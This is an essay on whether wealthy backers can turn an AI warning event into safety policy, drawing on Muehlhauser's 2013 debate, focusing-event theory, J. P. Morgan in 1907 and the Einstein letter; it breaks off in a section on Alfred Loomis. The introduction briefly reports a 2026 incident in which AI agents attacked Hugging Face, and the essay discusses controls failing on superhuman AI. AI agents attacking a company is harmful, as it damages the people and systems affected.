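# Wealthy backers and AI safety policy after a warning event

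## The claim about rich backers and a warning event

Since about 2014, several founders and funders of technology companies have warned that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe, even human extinction. Some control frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, and others give money to research and advocacy. Here, a wealthy backer is anyone who uses a private fortune or control of a large firm to promote a policy.

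One hopeful view of what such people can do for AI safety depends on a warning event. This is an incident, or a demonstration of what an AI system can do, that falls short of catastrophe but makes the danger visible to the public or to officials. The view, written out as an argument, goes roughly like this:

1. Some very rich people already believe that advanced AI is dangerous, and they want governments to act.
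2. They can reach heads of government, or the people who advise them.
3. What mainly stops governments from acting is disbelief.
4. A warning event will remove the disbelief.
5. So after a warning event, governments will adopt the policy that the backers want.

The conclusion doesn't strictly follow, because it also requires the backers to want roughly the same thing. Otherwise, one backer's spending may cancel out another's. The backers also deserve credit only if the government wasn't about to act anyway.

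Eight episodes bear on different parts of the argument. J. P. Morgan, the banker who led the private rescue in the Panic of 1907, already had access, so his case bears mostly on the conclusion, which concerns whether the law that follows a crisis is the one the rich man wanted. The letter to President Roosevelt that Albert Einstein signed in 1939 and the wartime work of the financier Alfred Loomis bear on access. Michael Bloomberg's campaign for gun laws after the 2012 shooting at Sandy Hook Elementary School is a hard case for the premise about disbelief, because hardly anyone in Congress doubted that the killings had happened. After COVID-19, donors to pandemic preparedness could point to a full catastrophe, which is more than any warning event offers.

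Among the AI episodes, the warnings of 2014–2023 show how much belief and access can achieve without a large incident. The fights over state AI laws and election money test the assumption that rich people agree. The warning events came in 2026, first a capability demonstration with Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview, and then an incident in which AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

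### Muehlhauser's question in 2013

An earlier version of the argument did not involve rich backers. Luke Muehlhauser was head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit, when he wrote *Will the world's elites navigate the creation of AI just fine?* (Muehlhauser, 2013). He asked whether the world's decision-makers would cope with human-level AI without special efforts from the few people already worried about it.

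Muehlhauser set out a hopeful argument, which he did not endorse and whose structure he credited to Carl Shulman. On this argument, elites will probably take safety measures if visible signals precede AI. They took effective measures against asteroids and put large resources into climate change, and self-interest may favour caution about AI more than caution about the climate. Visible signals probably will precede AI, because conceptual insights often take years of tweaking and performance in fields such as vision and speech mostly improves smoothly. Observers could also chart progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable AI systems. Elites will therefore probably take safety measures, and if they do, they will manage, because they can find the best experts by crude signs such as Nobel prizes, early AI systems can help to solve safety problems, and arms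 races are not insurmountable. Muehlhauser noted that the argument as stated was not deductively valid.

The "visible signals" play the same role here as the warning event does in the argument about backers, but in Muehlhauser's account elites respond on their own. If they would, rich backers add little because the policy would come anyway, and if elites would never respond, backers can't help much either. Backers matter only if officials would act on a proposal brought at the right moment by someone they trusted, and would not act without it.

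Muehlhauser gave three reasons for taking little comfort. He argued that elites often fail to act effectively despite plenty of warning, and had listed the 2008 financial crisis, climate change and the Iraq War among their failures. He also put the chance that AI would arrive without visible signals above 10%, and he expected the elites' safety measures to be insufficient. The first reason seems the most damaging to the argument about backers, because it means officials can see and believe a warning and still do nothing useful. Nate Soares, who later led MIRI, has likewise argued that warning events would change little.

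One commenter asked whether AI was like CFCs, CO2 or hacking. CFCs, the gases that damaged the ozone layer, were cheap to ban. The commenter thought the remedy for CO2 was just as simple (cap emissions and let firms trade permits) but too costly to be politically acceptable. Everybody wants a solution to hacking, but nobody has one. A ban on AI research might be as costly as the CO2 remedy and as difficult as stopping hackers, since it means stopping people from writing code. If that is right, a warning event could convince everyone of the danger without making a ban any less costly or easier to enforce.

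In another exchange, a commenter objected that whoever holds back on AI bears the losses alone, in money, pride and the chance to publish first, while the whole world shares the harm from carrying on. This is the same incentive problem as climate change. Somebody replied that people aren't told "you and your family will die of this" about climate change. The first commenter answered that people do not automatically change their behaviour when they hear of a danger to themselves.

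Wei Dai, a cryptographer, worried that rewards and punishments, trade and legal institutions may control AI systems up to roughly human level and then fail on systems well above it. Meanwhile, deployment without incident would lull elites into spending more on capabilities and less on the harder kinds of control. Dai expected them to scramble at the last minute once they became alarmed, probably too late to make a difference. If Dai is right, a warning event could persuade everyone and still come too late for policy to help.

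Jonah Sinick, a former researcher at the charity evaluator GiveWell, was the optimist of the thread and came closest to making the claim about rich backers. He pointed out that states had used only two nuclear weapons, although more than 10,000 existed. He also thought that power and wealth were moving towards more rational people, and that wealthy people have political bargaining power. A critic replied that power is evidence of a talent for gaining a reputation in one's own field, not of an understanding of AI, and that an official who thinks "you can just unplug the thing" may be worse than useless once he is motivated. This reply seems right as far as it goes, though it applies less to a rich founder of an AI company than to a senator.

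Another commenter raised geomagnetic storms, which threaten critical infrastructure. Congress had not responded to that threat despite a scientific consensus. At MIRI's request, Sinick later examined how policy-makers had handled past events comparable to the invention of artificial general intelligence. He set the storms aside because they threaten far less than AI would. MIRI published a summary of his work as *How well will policy-makers handle AGI?* (2013).

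Muehlhauser answered his own question "probably not" in *Elites and AI* (2013), a collection of stated opinions that he warned represented no particular group and was not strong evidence. It is still useful for seeing where people disagree. Anna Salamon of MIRI and the economist James Miller both started from the premise that nobody profits if AI kills everyone. Salamon concluded that everyone has a strong incentive to solve the problem, while Miller concluded that an investor can ignore it, because a bet on AI either pays off or stops mattering. The economist Robin Hanson called Miller's assumptions extreme, without explaining why. If Miller is right, a backer who also owns an AI company has a reason to keep building whatever he tells the president.

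The AI researcher Paul Christiano expected society to meet slightly easier control problems before each hard one, and to have economic incentives to solve them along the way. Dai thought much the same series of manageable problems would give false reassurance. How a minor AI incident affects policy depends a good deal on which of them is right.

### Focusing events and policy windows

Political scientists have asked similar questions about other dangers since the 1980s. John Kingdon's 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* described three largely independent streams. The first is problems competing for attention. The second is proposals, which experts and officials work on whether or not anyone is listening. The third is politics, which includes elections, party strength, interest groups and the public mood. A policy window is the short period when a law can pass because a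 problem, a ready proposal and political will coincide.

Kingdon gave a large role to policy entrepreneurs, whom *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity* (DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis) describes as individuals who invest considerable time, energy and resources in promoting change. A wealthy backer is a policy entrepreneur with unusually large resources. The book also records a standing complaint about Kingdon's framework, that scholars use its terms without agreeing on what they mean. This makes it rather easy to look at a law that passed and declare that a policy window must have been open.

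Kingdon also coined the term "focusing event" for a shock that pushes a problem onto the agenda. Thomas Birkland tightened the definition in 1997, and DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021), in *During Disaster*, treat his version as the standard one. Such an event is sudden and relatively rare. It harms a definable place or community, or suggests that one could be harmed, and policy-makers and the public learn of it at virtually the same time. Birkland writes of "potential" focusing events because nobody can tell in advance how much attention an event will draw.

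A warning event can meet this definition, since suggested harm is enough, but not every warning event does. If a developer privately shows officials what a new model can do, the public may hear of it months later or never, and the officials feel no outside pressure.

Even a true focusing event only draws attention to a problem. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) write that policy may change dramatically only when policy-makers have both the willingness and the ability to solve the problem. *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (Signé, 2026) reviews research that splits Kingdon's window into an agenda window, when a problem is matched with a proposal, and a decision window, when supporters must get that proposal past party numbers and veto powers. Access to a president may be enough to put a proposal on the agenda but far from enough to win the vote.

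Opponents of change also respond to events. Birkland (1998), in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, found that interest groups often actively try to expand or contain an issue after an event. Birkland (2019), in the conference paper *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, revised part of his theory, calling his earlier account too mechanical. He argued that an event can break a deadlock or speed up an existing trend, but does not create new politics by itself. Supporters of change have to act quickly because their opponents only need to delay action until the alarm fades and the drawbacks of acting become apparent.

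The US Oil Pollution Act of 1990 is an example of a law that did pass in such a window. The US ocean agency NOAA gives the dates in *30 Years Ago*. Representative Walter B. Jones introduced the bill on 16 March 1989, eight days before the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled almost 11 million gallons of oil into Alaskan waters. More spills followed, including three in less than 24 hours that June, off Rhode Island, in the Delaware River and in the Houston Ship Channel (NOAA 2015). The House passed the bill by 375 votes to 5 in November, and the Senate passed an amended version that the House did not accept. Both chambers finally approved the act unanimously, and President George H. W. Bush signed it on 18 August 1990, nearly seventeen months after the Alaskan spill.

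DeLeo, Taylor and their co-authors credit the Exxon Valdez spill with overcoming a long legislative deadlock, but a bill already before the House and a string of further accidents also helped. *The Oil Pollution Act of 1990*, an article in the journal *Natural Resources and Environment*, presents crisis followed by law as a familiar pattern, with the toxic waste at Love Canal and the Bhopal disaster as other instances. These examples don't show how typical the pattern is, because they leave out crises that led to no law.

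The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, by contrast, did no visible damage. According to Birkland, this allowed the industry to tell Congress that its layered safety systems had worked. An AI incident that stops short of catastrophe could be interpreted the same way.

### Channels of influence and grades of policy action

A channel of influence is the means a backer uses. There are five:

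- Public statement: open letters, interviews, testimony. It costs little and works mainly on the problem stream, by telling people what an event means.
- Private access to officials, from a phone call to a seat on an advisory body. Outsiders often learn of it late, from memoirs or leaks, which makes its effect hard to judge.
- Philanthropy, meaning gifts to research institutes, universities and advocacy groups. Its natural use is to have a proposal ready before the event comes.
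- Election money, including gifts to super PACs, US committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate that spending with candidates.
- Decisions inside a firm that the backer controls, such as delaying a product or letting inspectors in. These need no vote, but they bind only the one firm, and the owner can reverse them.

All five are also available to the other side. Signé reports an argument by Khanal and colleagues that the big technology companies have become "super policy entrepreneurs". In this account, the companies highlight some problems over others, offer their own platforms as the solution, and pay for lobbying and research, so they depend less on waiting for a policy window.

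Policy action here means a government measure, and it comes in four grades. The lowest is a government-sponsored voluntary commitment, which nobody can compel a company to keep. Executive action is stronger because a president's order binds federal agencies, but the next president can cancel it. A statute, the next grade, must pass a legislature and stands until a legislature repeals it or a court strikes it down. The highest grade is enforcement, when an agency or court makes somebody comply or pay.

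The grade describes a measure's form, not its content. DeLeo and colleagues point out that many laws passed after disasters do little more than send extra money to existing institutions. An executive order with real demands may do more than such a statute.

### What a backer may obtain

A backer's "success" can mean three things, which makes it easy to credit backers with too much. A backer may get attention, such as hearings, headlines or a meeting with the president. A backer may also get a measure of some kind, or the specific measure he or she asked for. The last of these is the success claimed in the argument about warning events.

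After the Exxon Valdez spill, people who wanted Congress to act on oil spills got a statute, passed by unanimous votes, but the industry had limited the law's cost "in significant ways", according to a contemporary assessment quoted in Environment Hawai‘i's *Congress Gets Tough On Spillers*. The act set a basic liability for tankers above 3,000 gross tons of $10 million or $1,200 per gross ton, whichever was larger. The first two years of the Exxon Valdez cleanup had cost more than $2 billion.

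The gap may be harder to see with AI, because some of the people asking for rules own the companies the rules would cover. A founder who asks for strict licensing and gets it may have made the world safer, shut out smaller competitors, or done some of both. Shutting out competitors this way is regulatory capture, in which rules come to serve the firms they are meant to restrain.

A policy might also have passed without the backer. Jones's bill was eight days old when the Exxon Valdez ran aground, so anyone who took up the cause in April 1989 and claimed credit for the law in August 1990 would have struggled to show that their support made a difference. The same doubt applies to any rich person who asks for a policy just after an event has made it popular. Dated drafts, meeting records and the plans officials already had can settle the question in some cases, and statistical studies of wealth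 and policy offer a rougher check across many issues.

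## J. P. Morgan and the Panic of 1907

The Panic of 1907 was a banking crisis that began in New York that October. It turned a recession into a slump that Moen and Tallman, in *The Panic of 1907*, rank as the worst in American history apart from the Great Depression. Industrial output fell by 17% in 1908. J. P. Morgan could easily get a hearing from the president or the Treasury, so if a crisis and good access were enough to get a rich man the law he wanted, Morgan should have got his.

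The United States had had no central bank since the charter of the last one expired in 1836. A bank lends out most of its deposits, so even a sound bank can run out of cash if all its depositors want their money at once. A central bank can act as lender of last resort, lending to sound banks until the alarm passes. The nearest thing in New York was the Clearing House, an association of banks that settled payments between its members and could lend to them in an emergency.

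### The copper corner and the trust companies

F. Augustus Heinze, a copper-mine owner who had moved into New York banking, tried in mid-October to corner the stock of the United Copper Company. He believed that traders had borrowed his shares and sold them, hoping to buy them back for less. If he bought up the shares in circulation and then demanded his own back, these traders would have to buy from him at whatever price he named. But he had misjudged how many shares other people held. When those people offered their shares for sale, the price fell from $36 to $10 on 16 October, according to Tallman and Moen in *Lessons from the Panic of 1907*.

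Depositors then ran on the banks connected with Heinze and his associate Charles Morse. The Clearing House examined these banks, forced both men out and promised support. The runs stopped within days.

It had no such arrangement for trust companies, which were not members. Trusts had started out managing estates, but by 1907 they did most of what banks did. They kept about 5% of their deposits in cash, compared with 25% at national banks. They were also less regulated and more heavily indebted than banks (Liberty Street Economics, a blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, 2016). Their assets in New York had more than tripled in ten years, to almost $1.4 billion.

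### Morgan's decisions, 20 October to 6 November

On Friday 18 October news spread that Charles Barney, president of the Knickerbocker Trust, the city's third-largest trust, was an associate of Morse. Barney went to Morgan's home that Sunday, but Morgan refused to see him. On Monday the Clearing House refused to help the Knickerbocker because it was not a member. Morgan had sent Benjamin Strong, a young banker, to look at the trust's books, but Strong could not tell in the time available whether it was solvent, and Morgan declined to help. On Tuesday the Knickerbocker paid out $8 million in about three hours and then closed.

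Strong's uncertainty may not have been the whole reason. Moen and Rodgers (2022), in *How J. P. Morgan Picked the Winners and Losers in the Panic*, went through Morgan's records of the deals he had shared with other investors. Of almost 200 such deals between 1901 and 1907, only ten lost money. One was a salmon-canning venture that Barney had organised, in which Morgan lost $217,184 of the $500,000 he invested. Barney had apparently led the investors to believe that an important rival would join, when the rival had agreed to nothing. Morgan helped everyone else who asked him during the panic, and all of them except the stock exchange had done successful business with him before.

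Six applicants are too few for a statistical test, as Moen and Rodgers acknowledge. They also report a rival explanation from the historian Mary O'Sullivan, that Strong could not vouch for the Knickerbocker partly because it was heavily invested in industrial securities. They speculate that a loan to the Knickerbocker might have prevented the panic altogether. The Knickerbocker reopened in March 1908, which suggests that it was not hopeless, but it needed $2.4 million of new capital to do so. Barney had nobody to appeal to, whatever Morgan's reason was.

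The run moved to the Trust Company of America, the second-largest trust in the city. Strong began examining its books after two o'clock on Wednesday morning and told Morgan that afternoon that it was basically sound. Morgan got about $3 million to it just before closing time. Depositors had withdrawn $13 million that day, and over two weeks they withdrew $47.5 million of the nearly $60 million on deposit. Morgan's group kept both it and the smaller Lincoln Trust open.

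On Thursday 24 October the stock exchange ran short of money. Brokers relied on call loans, which they secured with shares and had to repay on demand. The interest rate on these loans reached 100% a year. Morgan told the president of the exchange to announce that $25 million was available from a group of national banks, and brokers borrowed about $19 million of it. On Friday he raised roughly $10 million more and barred brokers from using it to buy shares on credit.

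On Saturday the Clearing House issued emergency certificates that its members could use in place of cash to pay one another. Its banks also restricted withdrawals. Tallman and Moen describe both steps as illegal. The next week the mayor of New York told Morgan that the city could not pay its short-term debts. Morgan and two other bankers agreed to underwrite $30 million of city bonds.

By the start of November, the brokerage Moore and Schley was close to failing. It had borrowed $25 million against a large block of shares in the Tennessee Coal, Iron and Railroad Company, and a forced sale would have driven down their price and probably set off more failures. Morgan backed a plan for US Steel, which he had helped create, to buy the shares with its own bonds, so the deal required no cash. He overruled US Steel's finance committee, which had advised against the purchase.

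US Steel already had about 60% of the steel market, and President Theodore Roosevelt was known for attacking monopolies. Two of the company's leaders, Elbert Gary and Henry Clay Frick, took a night train to Washington and met Roosevelt on Monday 4 November, less than an hour before the exchange opened. He agreed not to oppose the deal.

Roosevelt's assurance was the quickest legal concession Morgan's side obtained from the government. It needed no vote or public money, since Roosevelt only had to refrain from enforcing a statute. It also let US Steel absorb a competitor, so some people later suspected that Morgan had exploited the panic. The assurance did not bind the next president, William Howard Taft, whose administration sued to break up US Steel in 1911 and cited the purchase against it.

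Over the same weekend, Morgan would give further help only if the trust companies rescued their weakest members. He is said to have locked their presidents in his library until they agreed, shortly before five in the morning. Tallman and Moen put the loan the presidents promised at $25 million, while Moen and Rodgers put it at only $6 million. The panic began to ease once the trusts formed a group to support each other.

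### How much of the money was Morgan's

Moen and Rodgers estimate that the loans Morgan organised came to about $96 million. His books record direct pledges of only $1,512,500, less than 2% of the total, although the press put his own contribution at $50 million. The rest of the loans came from others he had persuaded, above all the Clearing House banks. His firms lost $21.5 million in 1907.

Other sources supplied at least as much money. The clearing houses issued about $458 million in certificates and notes nationwide, and new gold, silver, banknotes and government deposits added about $220 million to the money supply. The Treasury secretary, George Cortelyou, placed between $54 million and $64 million in national banks across the country, according to the magazine Financial History (2023). By mid-November the Treasury had only $5 million of working capital left.

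Morgan also influenced where some of the public money went. Cortelyou deposited $25 million in New York banks on 24 October. The law barred him from lending directly to the stock exchange, but he later testified that the leading financiers had decided how best to use the deposits. Tallman and Moen conclude that Morgan in effect controlled nearly all the funds used against the panic. He could do this because bankers and officials would follow him, and his fortune alone would not have been enough.

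The panic would probably have ended without Morgan, though later and after more failures. Moen and Rodgers think the timing of his loans, which came near the start of the panic, may have mattered more than their size. The economist Oliver Sprague, who wrote a history of the crisis for a government commission, argued that Morgan's improvised pools would have been unnecessary if the Clearing House had issued its certificates as soon as the trusts were in trouble. Even after the runs stopped, banks went on restricting cash withdrawals until about January, and gold imports seem to have contributed much to the recovery.

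### A stopgap law and a secret draft

Some bankers had wanted a central bank before the panic. Jacob Schiff, head of the investment bank Kuhn, Loeb, had warned the New York Chamber of Commerce that without one the country would suffer the worst money panic in its history. But the United States had been through severe panics in 1873 and 1893 without creating a central bank.

In *Why Didn't the United States Establish a Central Bank* (1999), Moen and Tallman asked how the panic of 1907 differed from earlier ones. A large part of their answer is that it struck mainly at the trust companies. The New York banks had believed that the Clearing House could handle a crisis, but this one started among institutions it did not cover and spread to the banks' own markets. If they are right, the panic's most important converts to reform were bankers, who were in a position to lobby for it.

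In May 1908, about seven months after the panic, Congress passed a first law, the Aldrich–Vreeland Act. It let groups of national banks issue emergency currency and set up the National Monetary Commission, under the Republican senator Nelson Aldrich, to propose a lasting reform. In the *Introduction* to their 2025 book on Morgan, Moen and Rodgers find echoes of his methods in the act's terms. Congress could agree quickly on a version of what bankers had just done, but it left the harder questions of whether to have a central bank and who should run it to the commission.

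The bankers' answer came from a private meeting. Richardson and Romero, in *The Meeting at Jekyll Island*, give the dates as 20 to 30 November 1910 and list six participants, who met at a club off the coast of Georgia:

- Nelson Aldrich
- Arthur Shelton, Aldrich's secretary
- A. Piatt Andrew, assistant secretary of the Treasury
- Henry Davison, a partner in Morgan's firm, who had helped to assess the trusts in 1907
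- Frank Vanderlip, president of National City Bank
- Paul Warburg of Kuhn, Loeb

Financial History (2015) calls Warburg the "first among equals". He wanted a central bank independent of the federal government, as in Europe, but divided into a network to suit a large country. The participants did not admit until the 1930s that they had met. They had good reason for secrecy, since a reform that Wall Street was known to have written would have been easy to attack.

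Their timing was bad, because Democrats had won the House of Representatives earlier that month and the plan was named after Aldrich, a leading Republican. Aldrich sought the bankers' support first. The Mises Institute's *Culmination at Jekyll Island* recounts that in February 1911 he gathered twenty-three of the most important bankers at a closed conference in Atlantic City, where they endorsed the plan. The bankers had a finished proposal, but Congress did not pass it because the political will was missing.

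### The inquiry into the "money trust"

In February 1910 the humor magazine *Puck* put Morgan on its cover and asked why Uncle Sam should establish a central bank when "Uncle Pierpont is already on the job". Morgan was seventy at the time of the panic, so the country could not have relied on him for much longer. Many people were also alarmed that one private citizen could decide which companies survived.

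In 1912 a House subcommittee under Arsène Pujo of Louisiana began to investigate whether a few financiers formed a "money trust" that controlled the country's credit. Samuel Untermyer, the committee's lawyer, pressed Cortelyou on how much of the rescue's $25 million each bank had received. Cortelyou could not remember, and he could not say whether the Treasury had kept a record. When Untermyer asked Morgan about the basis of credit, Morgan replied that it was character, and that a man he did not trust "could not get money from me on all the bonds in Christendom". Moen and Rodgers wonder whether he had Barney in mind.

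Pujo submitted the House of Representatives' *Report of the Committee Appointed Pursuant to House Resolutions 429 and 504* (1913) on 28 February 1913. The majority found a "vast and growing concentration of control of money and credit" (quoted in the encyclopedia entry *Pujo Committee*). Morgan owned shares in a handful of banks and trusts that together had placed 341 directors in 112 corporations, with resources of $22 billion. He died a month after the report appeared. Louis Brandeis, a lawyer and ally of the new president, Woodrow Wilson, then used the committee's evidence in *Other People's Money* to argue that a few men controlled American business.

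The committee's main evidence against Morgan was the same connections that had allowed him to raise $25 million in an afternoon. The inquiry also made it harder for any politician to put men like him in charge of a new central bank.

### Who would control the central bank

Wilson signed the Federal Reserve Act on 23 December 1913, more than six years after the Knickerbocker closed. The twelve Reserve Banks opened about a year later, according to the Atlanta Fed.

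The bankers' draft and the enacted law differed most clearly in who sat on the governing board. Under the Aldrich plan, according to *Aldrich Plan (1910)*, a national board of commercial bankers would have coordinated fifteen regional institutions. The act instead created a seven-member Federal Reserve Board in Washington. Its members were the secretary of the Treasury, the comptroller of the currency (who supervised national banks), and five people whom the president appointed with the Senate's consent. Carter Glass, the Democrat who steered the bill through the House, had at first planned to give bankers a minority of the seats, but Wilson refused.

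Bankers kept more power over the regional Reserve Banks. Member banks elected six of the nine directors of each Reserve Bank, although three of those six had to come from commerce, farming or industry. The board in Washington chose the other three. Benjamin Strong, who had examined the trusts' books for Morgan, became head of the New York bank, the most important of the twelve.

Writers on the Federal Reserve still disagree about how far the Federal Reserve Act was the bankers' law. The Mises Institute, which is hostile to central banking, says the act's structure was "virtually the same" as that of the Jekyll Island bill, and that reformers merely dropped Aldrich's name and presented it as a Democratic measure. The organisers of *A Return to Jekyll Island*, a centenary conference in 2010, also trace the act to the plan, but "with some modification". The *Pujo Committee* entry says the exposure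 of the bankers led to the act, which makes it look more like a response to their power than an exercise of it.

Much of this disagreement depends on which part of the law one looks at. The act kept the Aldrich plan's regional structure, its emergency loans to member banks and its currency that could expand when people wanted cash. The critics are right that bankers designed these parts. But "virtually the same" is hard to defend, because the act put presidential appointees in charge of the national board instead of bankers. The bankers lost that dispute over control, in which Warburg had wanted independence from the government.

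Morgan played a small part in the law. Moen and Rodgers credit him with no more than "tacit support" for founding the Federal Reserve, so the bankers' limited success belongs to Warburg, Vanderlip and Davison. Their draft gave Congress something detailed to work from, and without it a law might have come later or in a cruder form. It is less likely that no law would have passed, because both parties had taken up banking reform by 1913. The bankers probably also got further because Aldrich's name was not on the bill.

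## The Einstein letter, Alfred Loomis and wartime research, 1939–1941

In October 1939 Franklin Roosevelt had to judge a warning about a bomb that nobody had built, whereas the panic that Morgan's side took to Theodore Roosevelt in 1907 was already in the newspapers. Germany had invaded Poland the month before, but the United States would not enter the war for another two years.

Between 1939 and 1941, two groups of private individuals tried to get the government to act. The physicist Leo Szilard drafted a letter about atomic bombs, Albert Einstein signed it, and Alexander Sachs, a Wall Street economist and friend of the president, took it to the White House. A year later Alfred Loomis, a rich banker with his own physics laboratory, helped found the laboratory that developed microwave radar in the United States. The government responded to both efforts, but it did much more for Loomis, and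 acted faster.

### A warning that few people could judge

Fission is the splitting of an atomic nucleus when a neutron strikes it. Chemists in Berlin discovered it in uranium in December 1938. If each split nucleus released more than one neutron on average, those neutrons could split more nuclei in a chain reaction that might release a huge amount of energy. Szilard, a Hungarian refugee who had been thinking about chain reactions since 1933, saw this possibility immediately.

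Szilard first tried to keep the news from Germany by persuading physicists not to publish on chain reactions. Those in the United States, Britain and Denmark agreed, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris refused, which defeated the plan. In April 1939 Joliot-Curie's group published a measurement of 3.5 neutrons per fission, which was too high (the accepted value is about 2.5) but well above one. A week later German officials held a secret meeting on fission, and a project in the war office followed immediately, according to the philosopher Toby Ord's *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022).

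American scientists also asked the Army and Navy for money and got none, as the US Department of Energy's *Committee on Uranium* recounts. The officers' refusal was partly understandable, because only specialists could tell what the discovery of fission meant, and the specialists disagreed. Enrico Fermi, who was working on chain reactions at Columbia University, thought in 1939 that a fission bomb was still too speculative to worry about much.

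Szilard at first wanted to warn Belgium, whose colony in the Congo had the best uranium ore. In July 1939 he and the physicist Eugene Wigner drove to Long Island to see Einstein, who knew the Belgian royal family. Einstein said he had not thought of a chain reaction. A friend then suggested that Szilard approach Sachs, who could get in to see the president. Sachs had already talked to Roosevelt about uranium, but Fermi and the head of Columbia's physics department had reported that a bomb was a remote prospect. Sachs offered to deliver a letter if someone with more prestige would sign it.

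In the letter, dated 2 August, Einstein wrote that a chain reaction now seemed almost certain and that extremely powerful bombs were conceivable, "though much less certain". A single bomb carried by boat might destroy a whole port, but it might be too heavy for an aircraft. He added that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovakian mines. He asked only for someone the president trusted to keep in touch with the physicists, attention to the supply of ore, and more money for experiments, possibly from private donors.

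Roosevelt did not hear all this until 11 October. The Department of Energy's *Einstein's Letter* says he took over two months to see Sachs after receiving the letter, and Szilard's circle saw the delay as a sign that he wasn't interested. According to the Library of Congress (2020), however, Sachs held the letter back until he could present it in person because he feared that it might be overlooked. The second account fits better with the meeting, where Sachs read the material aloud.

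At first Roosevelt was noncommittal and worried about finding the money. Sachs got himself invited to breakfast the next day, a second chance that an ordinary petitioner would not have had. By his own account, he told the president how Napoleon had turned away the inventor Robert Fulton, who had offered him steamships for an invasion of England. Roosevelt replied that Sachs wanted to make sure the Nazis "don't blow us up", and told an aide that this required action. Sachs seems to be the only source for the Napoleon story, but Roosevelt had clearly changed his mind overnight.

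### A committee and $6,000

On 19 October, Roosevelt (1939) wrote in *President Roosevelt’s response to Dr. Einstein* that he had convened a board to investigate and that Sachs would work with it. Lyman Briggs, a physicist who ran the National Bureau of Standards, chaired the board, which was called the Advisory Committee on Uranium. Its other members were an Army officer and a Navy officer. They met on 21 October with Sachs, Szilard, Wigner and a third Hungarian physicist, Edward Teller. On 1 November they recommended that the government pay for four tons of graphite and, if the first experiments went well, 50 tons of uranium oxide. In February 1940 Briggs released the first money, $6,000 for Fermi's group at Columbia, half from the Army and half from the Navy.

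The letter was a success, judged by what Einstein had asked for. The president had taken executive action within three months, and the physicists had their contact with the government. But the work then went slowly, for several reasons.

The committee depended on the armed forces for money, and its Army member doubted that a bomb was possible. Its job was to find out whether fission could be useful, not to build a bomb. At its second meeting, on 27 April 1940, it chose to continue in small steps, although Sachs and Szilard pressed for more.

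The committee had some scientific grounds for caution. Early estimates put the uranium needed for a chain reaction at several tons. Ord points out that for two years the American programme considered only bombs that used slow neutrons. Such a bomb would fizzle, because the heat would push the uranium atoms apart before the reaction had finished. A bomb using fast neutrons in uranium-235, a rare form of the metal, would not have this problem, but the Americans learned this from the British.

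Einstein signed two more letters to Roosevelt in the spring of 1940. In the letter of 25 April, which Hypertextbook reproduces, he asked for work "with greater speed and on a larger scale". He also took up Sachs's suggestion that a nonprofit organisation with its own trustees could raise funds for the research.

The scientists who had raised the alarm soon had less access as well. Szilard, Wigner and Teller had all attended the uranium committee's first meeting. In June 1940 Roosevelt placed the committee under a new body, the National Defense Research Committee (NDRC), and foreign-born scientists became ineligible for membership, in deference to the Army and Navy. In July the Army refused Einstein a security clearance. Those with research posts kept them, but other people now decided how to respond to the warning.

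Ord writes that the American effort was stuck in a "badly run, resource-poor committee" for three years. His description of the committee seems fair, but two years would be more accurate, since control changed hands in the autumn of 1941.

### The British report and Vannevar Bush

The new NDRC was the work of Vannevar Bush, an engineer who headed the Carnegie Institution, a research organisation in Washington. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, Bush sounded out other science administrators, made an ally of Roosevelt's closest adviser, Harry Hopkins, and cleared the plan with the armed forces and the scientific agencies before he saw the president. Unlike Sachs, who had alerted Roosevelt to an alarming possibility, Bush brought him a proposed organisation that the likely objectors had already accepted.

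The NDRC had its own money, so uranium research no longer depended on what the Army and Navy would spare. The NDRC could do research but lacked the authority to develop and procure weapons, so in June 1941 Bush persuaded Roosevelt to create a stronger body, the Office of Scientific Research and Development, with Bush as director. But by about then, the American scientists advising Bush had concluded that a bomb was possible in theory but too difficult to build soon.

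British scientists had reached a different conclusion. In March 1940 two refugee physicists in Birmingham, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, calculated that a bomb might need so little uranium-235 that an aircraft could carry it. A British government committee, code-named MAUD, had reported by mid-1941 that a bomb was feasible. It sent the report to the United States, where Briggs filed it without showing it to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, a physicist in the British programme, flew over to find out why nobody had replied. He spent his visit persuading American scientists, including Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley, that the report was right, and the argument reached Bush.

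Bush saw Roosevelt on 9 October 1941, almost exactly two years after Sachs did. According to the Department of Energy's *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb*, Roosevelt told him to move as fast as possible on research but not to start production without further permission, and said he could find the money. A review led by the physicist Arthur Compton confirmed the main British findings on 6 November. Compton's group estimated that separating enough uranium-235 would cost $50–100 million. Bush sent the review to Roosevelt on 27 November.

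Japan attacked Pearl Harbor ten days later. The attack removed the limits on the programme, but it can't have caused the programme's revival, because Roosevelt had already told Bush to hurry. Roosevelt approved Bush's report in a handwritten note on 19 January 1942, and by that spring the programme had a clear goal and plenty of money. Later in 1942 the Army took charge of full-scale bomb production, as the Manhattan Project. Ord puts spending at about $15 million in the three years before the government committed itself and $1.8 billion in the three years after.

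### Alfred Loomis at Tuxedo Park

Loomis had made his fortune by financing public utilities, and he sold out shortly before the crash of 1929. In 1926 he had set up a private laboratory at Tuxedo Park, about 35 miles from Manhattan. In the National Academy of Sciences' *Alfred Lee Loomis* (1983), the physicist Luis Alvarez describes him spending his days on Wall Street and his evenings and weekends in the laboratory. Alvarez thought Loomis was one of the most influential physicists of the century. By his own account, Alvarez had been close to Loomis for thirty-five years, so that judgment needs some discounting.

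Loomis also had a place in the institutions that later ran wartime science. He joined the governing board of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 1931, according to SNAC's archival catalogue entry, *Loomis, Alfred L. (Alfred Lee), 1887-1975*. A March 1940 photograph in the Nuclear Museum's *Early Government Support* (2014) shows him at Berkeley with Bush, Lawrence, Arthur Compton, MIT president Karl Compton and Harvard president James Conant. Three months later Bush was running the NDRC, and Loomis became chairman of its Microwave Committee.

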